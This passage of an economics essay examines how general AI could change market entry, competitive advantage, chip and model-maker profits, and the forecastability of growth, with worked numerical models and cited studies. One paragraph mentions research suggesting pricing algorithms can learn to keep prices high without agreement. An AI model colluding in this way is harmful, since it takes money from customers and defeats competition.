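The price is then n/(n − 1) times the unit cost. Of each dollar of sales, 1/n is left after production costs, and each firm's sales are S/n, so it has S/n² left to cover F. New firms enter as long as that is enough:

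number of firms = √(S/F), rounded down

With yearly spending of $100 million and a unit cost of $1, the model gives these results:

| Entry cost F per year | Firms | Price | Units sold | Left per firm after production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 2 | $2.00 | 50 million | $25 million |
| $10 million | 3 | $1.50 | 67 million | $11 million |
| $4 million | 5 | $1.25 | 80 million | $4 million |
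| $1 million | 10 | $1.11 | 90 million | $1 million |

If AI cuts the entry cost from $25 million to $1 million, the number of firms rises from 2 to 10, and the price falls from twice the unit cost to about 1.1 times the unit cost. Profit after entry costs is zero in both cases. Customers spend the same $100 million but get 80 percent more units, so the whole gain goes to them. If AI also halved the unit cost, they would get 180 million units, 3.6 times as many as at the start, and the firms would still make no profit after entry costs. *Cournot Industry Performance*, from an open textbook, explains that, in general, entry can bring profits close to zero even when the price stays above the cost of making one more unit.

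If the two original firms borrowed to build their systems and still owe $25 million a year each, they now have $1 million a year to pay it with. The investor Jordi Visser, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Some simple economics of AI?*, expects this kind of market, in which more companies can start but fewer can dominate.

The result depends on how much of the entry cost AI can remove. If AI can't remove $10 million of the original $25 million because it pays for warehouses or regulatory compliance, the market supports only three firms and the price stays at 1.5 times the unit cost. Entry costs could rise if firms had to outspend each other on AI to stay in the market.

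The model also assumes that firms compete. *Agentic Inequality* cites research by Calvano and colleagues suggesting that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. If algorithms held the price at $2 while entry cost only $1 million, firms would keep entering until there were fifty. Customers would gain nothing, and the $50 million left after production costs would be spent on entry. But it would be difficult, even for algorithms, to keep fifty firms from undercutting each other.

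Finally, the firms in the model are identical, which rules out competitive advantage. Suppose instead that one firm has a method its rivals cannot copy, and it makes each unit for 80 cents while they spend $1. With an entry cost of $1 million, seven rivals enter and roughly break even. The low-cost firm takes 28 percent of sales and earns about $7 million a year after its entry cost. Barney and Reeves allow for this case when they say AI may increase the value of an advantage that rivals cannot reproduce with AI. Cheap entry alone would not remove the low-cost firm's profit. Its rivals would also need AI that could work out the method or find one just as cheap.

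## The case that advantage would move to other owners, and the evidence from firms

Some people expect general AI to move competitive advantage to new owners instead of ending it. They think cheap intelligence would raise the value of things it cannot reproduce, such as advanced chips, electricity, access to customers, private data, licences and trust.

Suppose people will pay $100 for an online course that costs $60 to produce, and only one website reaches them. The website's owner can charge producers at most $40 a sale. If AI cuts the production cost to $5 and anyone can make an equally good course, the owner can charge up to $95. Customers still pay $100, and producers still earn nothing beyond their costs. If a second website reached the same people, the two would compete, and customers would get most of the saving. An asset that AI cannot copy brings large profits only if its owners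 face little competition or, as with chips and electricity, if supply cannot grow as fast as demand.

### When companies outspend each other

The earlier calculation of free entry took the cost of entering a market as given, but companies can often choose to spend more on research or advertising to win customers from each other. The economist John Sutton calls such spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991). It is endogenous because firms choose it, and sunk because they cannot get the money back if they fail. Training an AI model fits this description well, since a company can buy more computing power to get a better model but cannot recover the money if customers prefer someone else's.

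Ford and Stern (2011) summarize the theory in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. While the entry cost is fixed, a larger market brings in more firms. Once the market passes a certain size, though, firms start to compete by spending on quality. Further growth then increases this spending, and the number of firms slowly falls.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose n identical firms share a fixed amount of customer spending, and customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar. If one firm improves its product by 1 percent and its rivals do not, its income after production costs rises by:

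2(n − 1)²/n percent

With four firms, this is 4.5 percent. It is higher with more firms, because each has a smaller share and more customers to win from the others. Now let γ be the percentage by which spending on quality has to rise to make the product 1 percent better. Each firm spends more until the next dollar would bring in less than a dollar, which happens when:

quality spending ÷ income after production costs = 2(n − 1)²/(n × γ)

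This formula does not include the size of the market. If γ is 5, four firms each spend 90 percent of their income after production costs and make a small profit. Five firms would each spend 128 percent and lose money, so the fifth stays out. The table compares this with a market where entry costs a fixed $6.25 million a year.

| Customers' yearly spending | Firms with a fixed entry cost | Firms competing on quality | Quality spending per firm |
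|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4 | 4 | $5.6 million |
| $10 billion | 40 | 4 | $563 million |

The number of firms that survive depends on γ. A market with a γ of 2 supports two firms, and one with a γ of 16 supports nine. No one can yet measure γ for general AI.

A market with few firms can still be good for customers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, quality rises faster than price as the market grows, so customers get more for their money even though they have fewer suppliers.

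Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and later research on other industries supports most of his predictions. AI spending looks like the kind of escalation he describes. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. But companies that expected demand to grow would also invest more, even if they ignored each other.

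AI also differs from food in ways that could weaken the result. A rival can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, and get some of the quality without spending as much. Many customers also do not need the best quality. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses use language models on two marketplaces, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. Programmers chose models close to the best available, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. General AI might change this, since a drug company racing a rival to a discovery, for example, would have good reason to pay for the most capable system.

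### What an inventor needs besides the invention

The business scholar David Teece argued in 1986 that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and who controls its complementary assets, meaning whatever else a company needs to sell it, such as factories or a sales network. If copying is easy, owners of these assets can earn more than the inventor.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's theory to generative AI. They expect patents and secrecy to do little to keep rivals out, but think six complementary assets might:

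- computing power
- the ability to run models for many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- large amounts of data that are not public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Because large companies control most of these, Azoulay and colleagues predict that a few model makers will dominate and newcomers will be limited to building applications on top of their models, as they do on smartphones. They point out that rivals understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop well but still could not displace them. This is a strong argument against the idea that firms lose their advantage once AI can reproduce their know-how, at least for firms whose know-how was never the main barrier to competitors.

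Some of the six assets look less secure than others. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) finds that user feedback has helped AI companies much less than it helped search engines, because conversations with a model are harder to turn into automatic improvements. General AI could also do much of the work of writing benchmarks, improving safety procedures and running models efficiently, but it could not make chips without a factory or deduce private records it had never seen. Computing power and data are therefore the more likely long-run causes of concentration, if Azoulay and colleagues are right about it.

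Regulation can have a similar effect when compliance costs the same for a small firm as for a large one. In the earlier market, customers spend $100 million a year and entry costs $1 million, so ten firms compete. If new rules require each firm to spend $3 million a year on audits, only five can survive, and the price rises from $1.11 to $1.25. A tax of the same percentage on every firm's production costs would also raise the price but would not reduce the number of firms. Rules can also encourage entry, for example by requiring suppliers to let customers take their data with them.

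### Who profits from chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. These figures strongly support the view that money spent on AI can go to whoever owns a scarce input.

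The number of competitors also fits that view. Asoni and colleagues counted about 5 companies that manufacture AI chips, 20 that design them, 30 that rent out computing power, 85 that develop large models and 1,600 that sell applications. In their January 2026 assessment *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas still rate computing power as the most serious bottleneck.

Measures of concentration can vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares and equals 1 if a single firm has the whole market. For computing and hardware the index is 0.054, about the same as if 18 equal-sized firms shared the market. But these shares are based on the number of business relationships, so a small contract counts as much as a huge one. According to the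 OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone implies an index of at least 0.81 for this narrower market.

Nvidia's profits are weaker evidence about who would gain after general AI arrived. About 93 percent of its revenue comes from data centres, and its profits would fall if the boom in building them ended. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also started designing chips for their own use. Chip design is cognitive work, so general AI might let many more companies do it well. The profits could then move to the few companies that manufacture chips, whose factories take years to build, or to owners of power stations and grid connections.

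### Do model makers keep the profits?

In 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead over every other model maker. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

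Prices that low are hard to sustain when fixed costs are high. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, and each answer costs one cent to produce. If they undercut each other until an answer sells for one cent, neither recovers any of the billion. Eventually one of them gives up, they make their models different, or investors keep covering the losses. An Institute for New Economic Thinking summary of Korinek and Vipra's work puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with projections in the billions. One model can also serve many industries, which favours companies large enough to sell to all of them. A few suppliers could therefore come to dominate the market even though competition is fierce today.

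The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 percent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best available model at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. So far, this goes against the prediction that a few model makers would dominate, although developers could still drop out once investors become less willing to pay for ever larger training runs.

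Model makers can maintain their income even as prices fall. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of abilities matching those of the best 2023 models has dropped about a thousandfold. Yet the average price paid per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge, has stayed roughly constant because customers keep moving to better models. A model maker can therefore keep earning money from its newest model while its older ones become almost worthless, but it has to keep spending to do so, as in Sutton's theory.

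**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, put more pressure on prices. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that because of them, owning a model brings no lasting profit, however well funded its maker. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, with most of them serving open models. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

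Even so, open models accounted for less than 30 percent of usage. Customers seem to value qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Price also mattered less than expected, even when several companies offered the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut raised usage by only a little more than 1 percent. If customers saw the offers as identical, a company that cut its price slightly would win nearly all the business. The estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, however, and customers may switch more over months.

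Some prominent American companies have since adopted open models. A report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. These few examples don't show how much business American model makers are losing. The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would protect American suppliers from some of their cheapest competitors.

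If open models stay close behind the best closed ones, the first company to build general AI might have only a few months before others offered something similar. But a general AI that sped up its owner's research could widen the owner's lead, especially if the owner kept the best version for itself. Past turnover among leading models gives little guidance about that case, because those models need people to direct them.

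**Favouring its own products** is another way for a model maker to earn more. A company that sells both a model and a legal assistant built on it could give rival legal assistants slower service or higher prices. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* gives the precedent of Standard Oil, which used preferential railway rates to ruin competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this practice in a market with one dominant model supplier. In April 2026, however, businesses had three major suppliers, so a company treated badly by one could switch to another. The danger would be much greater if only one company had general AI.

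### How many models companies use

A customer who can easily change suppliers is harder to overcharge. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Of the 281 whose organisations used generative AI, 80 percent used more than one underlying model, and 38 percent used four or more. Of the 171 who answered the question about cloud providers, 47 percent used several. Asoni and colleagues conclude that companies are deliberately avoiding dependence on one supplier.

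The survey probably overstates how freely companies switch. Only 0.5 percent of the people invited took part. They all came from a Harvard mailing list on digital business and may well be keener on AI than most managers. An organisation also counts as using several models if one department tries a second chatbot. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and the fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

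Demirer and colleagues measured use directly and found much less variety. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the rest did over 90 percent of their work with one. These data have the opposite bias, because a company that used one model through Azure and another elsewhere would appear to use only one. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models during the period studied.

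Together, the two sources suggest that most companies have a main supplier and some experience with others. That experience may be enough to limit prices, since a company that has tested an alternative can credibly threaten to leave. The threat would be weaker if AI agents came to hold years of a company's records and routines. The OECD warns that large technology firms could also lock in customers by bundling AI with products they already use, even as model prices fall.

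### Start-ups with the same AI

If AI makes it cheaper to enter a market, more people should start companies. The number of US business applications is hard to use as evidence of this, because it jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. An experiment can separate the effect of AI from other changes.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every firm received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business skills (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The experiment therefore tested what firms gain from knowing where to use AI when they all have it.

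The firms with the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other group and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment but about the same number of workers. One start-up automated all of its bid preparation without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

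Most of the revenue gain went to the top tenth of firms, so the result does not mean that most start-ups nearly doubled their sales. If nine firms earn $1,000 each and one earns $10,000, raising only the largest firm's revenue to $27,100 makes average revenue 1.9 times as high.

This experiment gives some support to both sides of the debate. The lower need for investment makes entry easier, which fits the view that established firms will lose their advantage. But knowledge of where to use AI was scarce enough to produce large differences between firms with the same tools. That advantage may be brief, because the firms got the knowledge from case studies that rivals could also read. General AI might also find the best uses itself, making that knowledge unnecessary. The experiment included no established firms, so it cannot show whether the start-ups took business from them.

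AI advice does not help every small business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment in Kenya in which randomly chosen business owners received an assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. It could only give advice, though, and a more capable system might have done some of the work itself.

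*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-based firms had 25 percent fewer employees but similar valuations, so their valuation per employee was about a third higher. They also had fewer managers and entry-level workers relative to their size. This supports the idea that small teams can now do what used to take larger ones. However, the valuations reflect investors' hopes, and investors may have paid extra for anything connected with AI.

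Successful start-ups do not always stay independent. Asoni and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia bought 88 companies in and around the AI industry between 2015 and 2025, while all other chip, computing and model companies together bought 102. When a large company buys a start-up, the founder has gained from cheap entry, but the start-up has not become a lasting competitor.

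### Established firms and market power

Large firms have been quicker than small ones to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms in a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026 used AI in at least one part of the business. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60 percent. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, so even these early users had not reorganized around it.

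Adopting AI early can hurt an old firm. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to study American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that introduced AI into production became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained only later. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. This is direct evidence for the claim that established firms lose more when they adapt, but the study covered systems such as those that guide industrial machines. A general AI that could plan a firm's reorganisation might make the losses smaller or shorter.

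If AI strengthened the companies that use it, their market power should rise. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of company data, finds no significant link between market power and the use of older, non-generative AI. But markups, the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its cost of making one more unit, did rise faster at companies that patent AI inventions, especially in information technology.

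This pattern is consistent with the view that AI benefits its suppliers more than its users. But it is only a correlation, and companies with growing profits may have more money for research. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that studies can reach different conclusions because some measure inventing AI and others measure using it. All these studies also cover AI that most firms had only begun to use, so an advantage that takes ten years to erode would still appear intact in the data.

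### Software that customers can copy

Software companies offer an early test, since AI writes code especially well and a copy costs almost nothing to distribute. In October 2026, the 404 Media article *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* described mostly functional copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that people had made with AI. The article is about hobbyists who use AI to reconstruct the code of commercial games, work that once took teams of volunteers years.

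These copies show that the cost of writing a complex program protects its maker less than it used to, but not that customers will leave. Free alternatives to Microsoft Office have existed for more than twenty years, but most companies still pay for the original because their staff know it, their files work in it and someone is responsible for its security. The legal status of the AI-written copies is also unclear, and a large company is unlikely to run its accounts on software that a court might order it to delete. If general AI could maintain such a program, convert every file and train the staff, copyright and trust would be the main protections left.

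Investors marked down the shares of many software companies in 2026 because they took the threat seriously. A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can fall steeply while current profits hold up. For example, a company that earns $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion to investors who want a 10 percent return and expect the profits to last forever. If they expect the profits to stop after ten years, it is worth about $6.1 billion, or 39 percent less.

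The fall in prices is therefore evidence that investors are less confident about how long software companies' advantages will last, but investors have often been wrong about new technologies. The fall also doesn't show where the lost profits would go. Customers who wrote their own software with cheap, competing models would keep most of the money. If only one or two companies could supply AI good enough for the job, they could charge nearly as much as the old software cost.

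## Why some hold that the outcome cannot be forecast, and the replies

The arguments about growth and who would profit depend on a few numbers, such as how easily machines can replace people or how much a company must spend to improve an AI model. Nobody has measured these numbers in an economy with general AI. Some economists and commentators conclude, for reasons of varying strength, that even rough forecasts of the effects' size are worth little.

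### Not knowing which model applies

In June 2026, Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards human services, told Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that forecasts by individual economists like himself are not necessarily very useful. He gave the example of David Ricardo, who around 1820 first welcomed the new industrial machines, then decided they would take over most paid work and leave people unemployed. Machines did take over those jobs, but goods became cheaper, people spent what they saved on services, and new jobs appeared. Ricardo was wrong about employment because his model left out this new spending. According to Imas, the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is now higher than at any time except around 2000.

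Today's models can differ on the direction of a change as well as its size. In the earlier example of software and haircuts, a hundredfold fall in the price of software raises haircuts from 50 to 91 percent of spending if the elasticity of substitution is one half, but lowers them to 1 percent if it is 2. Economists lack the demand data to tell which value is closer to the truth, and even a good estimate might no longer be accurate once there are new things to buy.

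Imas's own answer is to start from a possible outcome and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. He tried this on a scenario in which AI shrinks the economy because workers lose their jobs and stop spending. He found that the owners of capital, who would receive the income instead, would have to reach a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and refuse to invest the rest. Both he and Trammell consider this very unlikely, since powerful AI would create so much to invest in. Economists can therefore more or less rule out some outcomes without knowing which of the others will occur.

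He also favours prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts. Combining forecasts works well when people make different mistakes, but it would help much less if nearly everyone left out the same thing, as Ricardo did.

### Small differences near a threshold

In models of explosive growth, the result depends on whether higher output makes growth speed up. A simple equation describes this:

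g = g0 × y^ε

Here g is the growth rate, g0 is its starting value, and y is output, measured so that it starts at 1. The exponent ε (no longer the elasticity of substitution) is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when output rises 1 percent. If ε is zero, growth stays at g0. If it is positive, every increase in output brings the next one sooner. Output after t years is then:

y = 1 ÷ (1 − ε × g0 × t)^(1/ε)

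Output becomes infinite when the part in brackets reaches zero, after 1/(ε × g0) years. The table starts from growth of 2 percent a year.

| ε | Growth after 25 years | Growth after 100 years | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 percent | – | after 50 years |
| 0.2 | 2.2 percent | 3.3 percent | after 250 years |
| 0.1 | 2.1 percent | 2.5 percent | after 500 years |
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | never |
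| −0.1 | 1.9 percent | 1.7 percent | never |

One of the economies in the last three rows is heading for infinite output, and another is slowing down. Yet after 25 years, an economist could not reliably tell the three apart, because recessions and booms move growth by more than a tenth of a point.

Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s shaped modern growth theory, made the same point about capital in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He imagined a country where 20 percent more capital raises output by slightly more than 21 percent. If the country invests a tenth of its output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow suspected that such a small departure from proportional returns might be undetectable in real data. He meant the example as a criticism of models that produce steady growth only if returns to capital are exactly constant, which he thought would take incredible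 luck, and not as a forecast. The 200-year figure also depends on his assumption that the capital stock is worth one year's output. With three and a half years' worth, roughly the US figure, it would take 700 years.

This is a strong argument against putting a date on a distant singularity, but a weaker one against forecasting the next few decades. In four of the five rows, growth is still close to 2 percent after a generation. The threshold also matters only if the economy ends up near it. In the earlier formula for automated research, the threshold is one. Automating nearly all production as well would move the economy from about two thirds to about 1.3. Small errors would then no longer determine whether growth sped up, but they would still affect how soon, particularly if growth was already fast. At a starting rate of 10 percent and an ε of 1, output becomes infinite after 10 years instead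 of 50.

### Estimates from a different economy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. These models assumed that people would keep behaving as they had in the past, even after a new policy gave them reasons to change. This objection is now known as the Lucas critique.

The classic example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches what firms expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation, because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more people. If firms expect 2 percent inflation and get 4 percent, unemployment falls to 4 percent. A government that found this pattern in its data might aim for 4 percent inflation every year. Firms would soon expect 4 percent, and unemployment would go back to 5 percent, because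 the pattern depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

General AI would change far more than one policy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, if people save 20 percent of output, growth becomes explosive once an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. But people choose how much to save partly based on what saving earns. If much higher returns led them to save 40 percent, this cost threshold would rise to about $40,000. If they felt so rich that they saved less than 20 percent, it would fall.

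Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that a policy does not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This helps less with AI, because AI changes the technology. Some limits would still hold, though. A country cannot add more capital in a year than it invests, and nobody has more than 24 hours a day in which to consume things. These limits rule out some outcomes but are not enough to produce a forecast.

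The critique weakens estimates on both sides, including Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity and the figures that supporters of explosive growth use for how quickly ideas get harder to find. These estimates might still hold after general AI arrives, but past data cannot show that they would.

### One or two comparable cases

Some hold that the outcome cannot be forecast because there are so few past cases to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster can learn from thousands of storms. World economic growth has clearly moved to a much higher level only once, during the Industrial Revolution, or twice if the spread of farming counts.

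Even if two past technologies were comparable to general AI and both greatly increased growth, they would be weak evidence that general AI will do the same. If each such technology had only a 22 percent chance of speeding up growth, two in a row would still do so about one time in twenty. If electricity and computers also count, the record is only two out of four, since US growth stayed near 2 percent after both. Historians also picked out the first two as turning points partly because growth sped up.

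The records of early growth are also poor. Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* relies on population estimates for ancient times because most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so total output mostly followed population. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one widely used set of figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." These figures are too rough to show whether growth jumped or accelerated slowly.

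Economists can draw some evidence from smaller events, such as industries adopting a machine or poor countries building factories quickly. The many examples help them estimate how long a single step might take, but are little help in predicting what happens when machines can do nearly every job at once.

### Errors that multiply

Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* points out that someone could predict the technology perfectly and still get the economy wrong. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, sets out the steps from AI's capabilities to its economic effects in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025). He starts with what AI can do and how much it speeds up work, then asks who adopts it, what they use it for, and how hiring and wages respond. Government policy and consumer demand add further steps.

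A Bank of America estimate shows how such a chain works. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’*, reports, the bank assumed that AI could transform 20 percent of tasks and that automation was worth its cost in 23 percent of those. It put the saving on automated tasks at 27 percent of labour costs, and labour at about half of all costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.6 percent

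This is the most that AI could add to labour productivity at 2026 abilities and prices. (The bank's own total is 0.66 percent, probably because the published inputs are rounded.)

Suppose the true value of each of the first three numbers could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. If all three should be doubled, the gain is 5 percent, and if all three should be halved, it is 0.08 percent. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical range of about 0.2 to 2 percent. But the errors are probably related, because better AI could do more tasks, make more of them worth automating and save more on each one. A forecaster who underestimated AI would therefore set all three numbers too low.

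Economists do not even agree on how to measure the first step, which is how exposed each job is to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures. Some use records of what people ask chatbots to do, while others use judgments of what AI could do in principle. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the measures differ most for jobs often described as at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

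The later steps, from capable AI to its economic effects, may matter more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If they are typical, experts will still disagree about growth after a more capable model appears.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike storms, companies, investors and governments react to forecasts. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a fictional account of the near future in which companies replace workers with AI, consumers stop spending and shares fall 38 percent. The next day IBM's shares fell 13 percent, their worst day since 2000, and DoorDash's fell 6.6 percent (Thompson, 2026, *Nobody Knows Anything*). The essay may not have caused all of these losses, but investors were clearly responding to a story as well as to company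 results.

Some forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Imas told Patel that if investors come to see companies that keep their staff as behind the times, managers may cut jobs to look modern, even when the cuts hurt the company. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, as when a government expects mass unemployment and acts in time to avoid it. Policymakers can also act on expected gains before they arrive. Axios reported that Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, thought AI's effect on productivity left room for lower interest rates.

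Forecasters can sometimes allow for these reactions. Suppose unemployment would reach 12 percent if the government did nothing, and the government lowers it by half a point for every point that forecasters predict. A forecast of 12 percent would then lead to unemployment of 6 percent, but a forecast of 8 percent would be correct even after the government had read it. To find that figure, forecasters must know how strongly the government will respond. Economists can estimate this kind of response for central banks, which have made enough interest rate decisions to study, but they have no record of a government responding to general AI.

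### How wide the ranges are without general AI

Long-run growth is hard to forecast even without general AI. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used data on income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to estimate growth over the next 50 and 100 years. For the United States, they found a 67 percent chance that average growth over 50 years would be between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year. At the low end, Americans would be about a third richer after 50 years, and at the high end nearly four times as rich. The 90 percent ranges for individual countries are typically about 5 percentage points wide.

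Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated median global growth per person of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.1 points. Growth one standard deviation below the median, 1.0 percent, would make the world about two and a half times as rich in 2100 as in 2010, while growth one standard deviation above it, 3.2 percent, would make it about seventeen times as rich. They concluded that existing forecasts greatly understated the uncertainty.

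These ranges depend on judgment. Müller and colleagues had to make a starting assumption about how far the underlying growth rate can drift over time, and more than a century of data barely changed that assumption. When they allowed for more drift, the range for future growth widened and the median fell. They found that a constant rate of 1.9 percent fits the rich countries' record at every date since 1900. But a slowly drifting rate could fit it too, so the record does not rule out the small values of ε in the earlier table.

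Explosive growth lies far outside both sets of ranges, but this is not good evidence against it. If growth followed a bell curve with the spread that Christensen and colleagues found, an average of even 10 percent a year would be more than seven standard deviations above the middle, which is practically impossible. However, the ranges reflect the kinds of surprise that occurred in the past, such as wars, depressions and rapid catch-up by poor countries. They give a fair idea of the uncertainty that would exist without general AI, which would add to it.

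### What the long trend can show

The simplest reply is that forecasting growth of about 2 percent a year works. People have repeatedly predicted that a new technology would break this trend or put most people out of work, but the trend has continued. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes Goldman Sachs, which says such predictions about labour have "a long history but a poor track record". Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, likewise starts by assuming that AI will not be fundamentally different from earlier shocks.

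This is a sensible starting point, but it gives less assurance than it seems to. If the chance of a major break in the trend were 2 percent every year, a run of 150 years without one would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The record therefore does not quite rule out a risk that high, though it is also compatible with no risk at all. At 2 percent a year, the chance of a break within the next 30 years would be 45 percent.

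The trend also comes from a period when people did a large share of the work, so it supports a forecast of near-normal growth only until AI can do most of that work.

### Conditional forecasts

Another reply is that conditional forecasts remain possible even if nobody can say when general AI will arrive. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar describes forecasts that hold everything else fixed as a way to learn from a simple model, not really as predictions. If two people's conditional forecasts differ, they can trace the difference to an assumption, such as how easily robots learn physical work.

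Cunningham argues that economists have made too few forecasts of general AI's economic effects. Most academic forecasts in effect assume that AI will stop improving, and in October 2025 he knew of only two concrete ones for general AI. This weakens the case that the effects cannot be forecast, since few people have seriously tried. He also compares the situation to early 2020, when governments deciding on lockdowns needed some idea of what would happen without them. A government that sets pensions or a company that builds a data centre relies on a forecast even if nobody writes it down, and others can criticise its assumptions only if they are made explicit.

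Attaching conditions to forecasts does not remove most of the disagreement, though. In one of the two forecasts that Cunningham found, output triples in 15 years, which is growth of about 8 percent a year. In the other, it grows tenfold by 2034, or nearly 30 percent a year.

### Taking unlikely outcomes seriously

People do not need a precise forecast to prepare for something important. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the economy grows 30 percent a year for ten years, and otherwise it grows 2 percent a year. After ten years, output would be almost 14 times its starting level in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. The probability-weighted average is about 2.5 times the starting level, and more than half of that comes from the unlikely case. Someone who planned only for the likely outcome would ignore most of the possible gain, and perhaps most of the danger.

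Climate economists already work with uncertainty of this kind. To estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, they need projections of income and population for roughly 300 years. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* replaces the five fixed scenarios in earlier US government estimates with a range of growth paths, and still produces a number that officials can use.

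The comparison with climate is imperfect because climate researchers can base their growth paths partly on past data. For general AI, the 10 percent in the example would be mostly judgment. But a government can often choose a policy without knowing whether the right figure is 5 or 20 percent, as long as it is clearly not zero.

### Whether ignorance favours one side

People sometimes argue that because nobody knows what AI will do, everyone should expect growth to continue as usual, while others argue from the same uncertainty that explosive growth is a serious possibility. Davidson's 2021 report, published by Open Philanthropy, includes a version of the second argument, that if economists don't understand why growth changed in the past, they should give some probability to another large increase.

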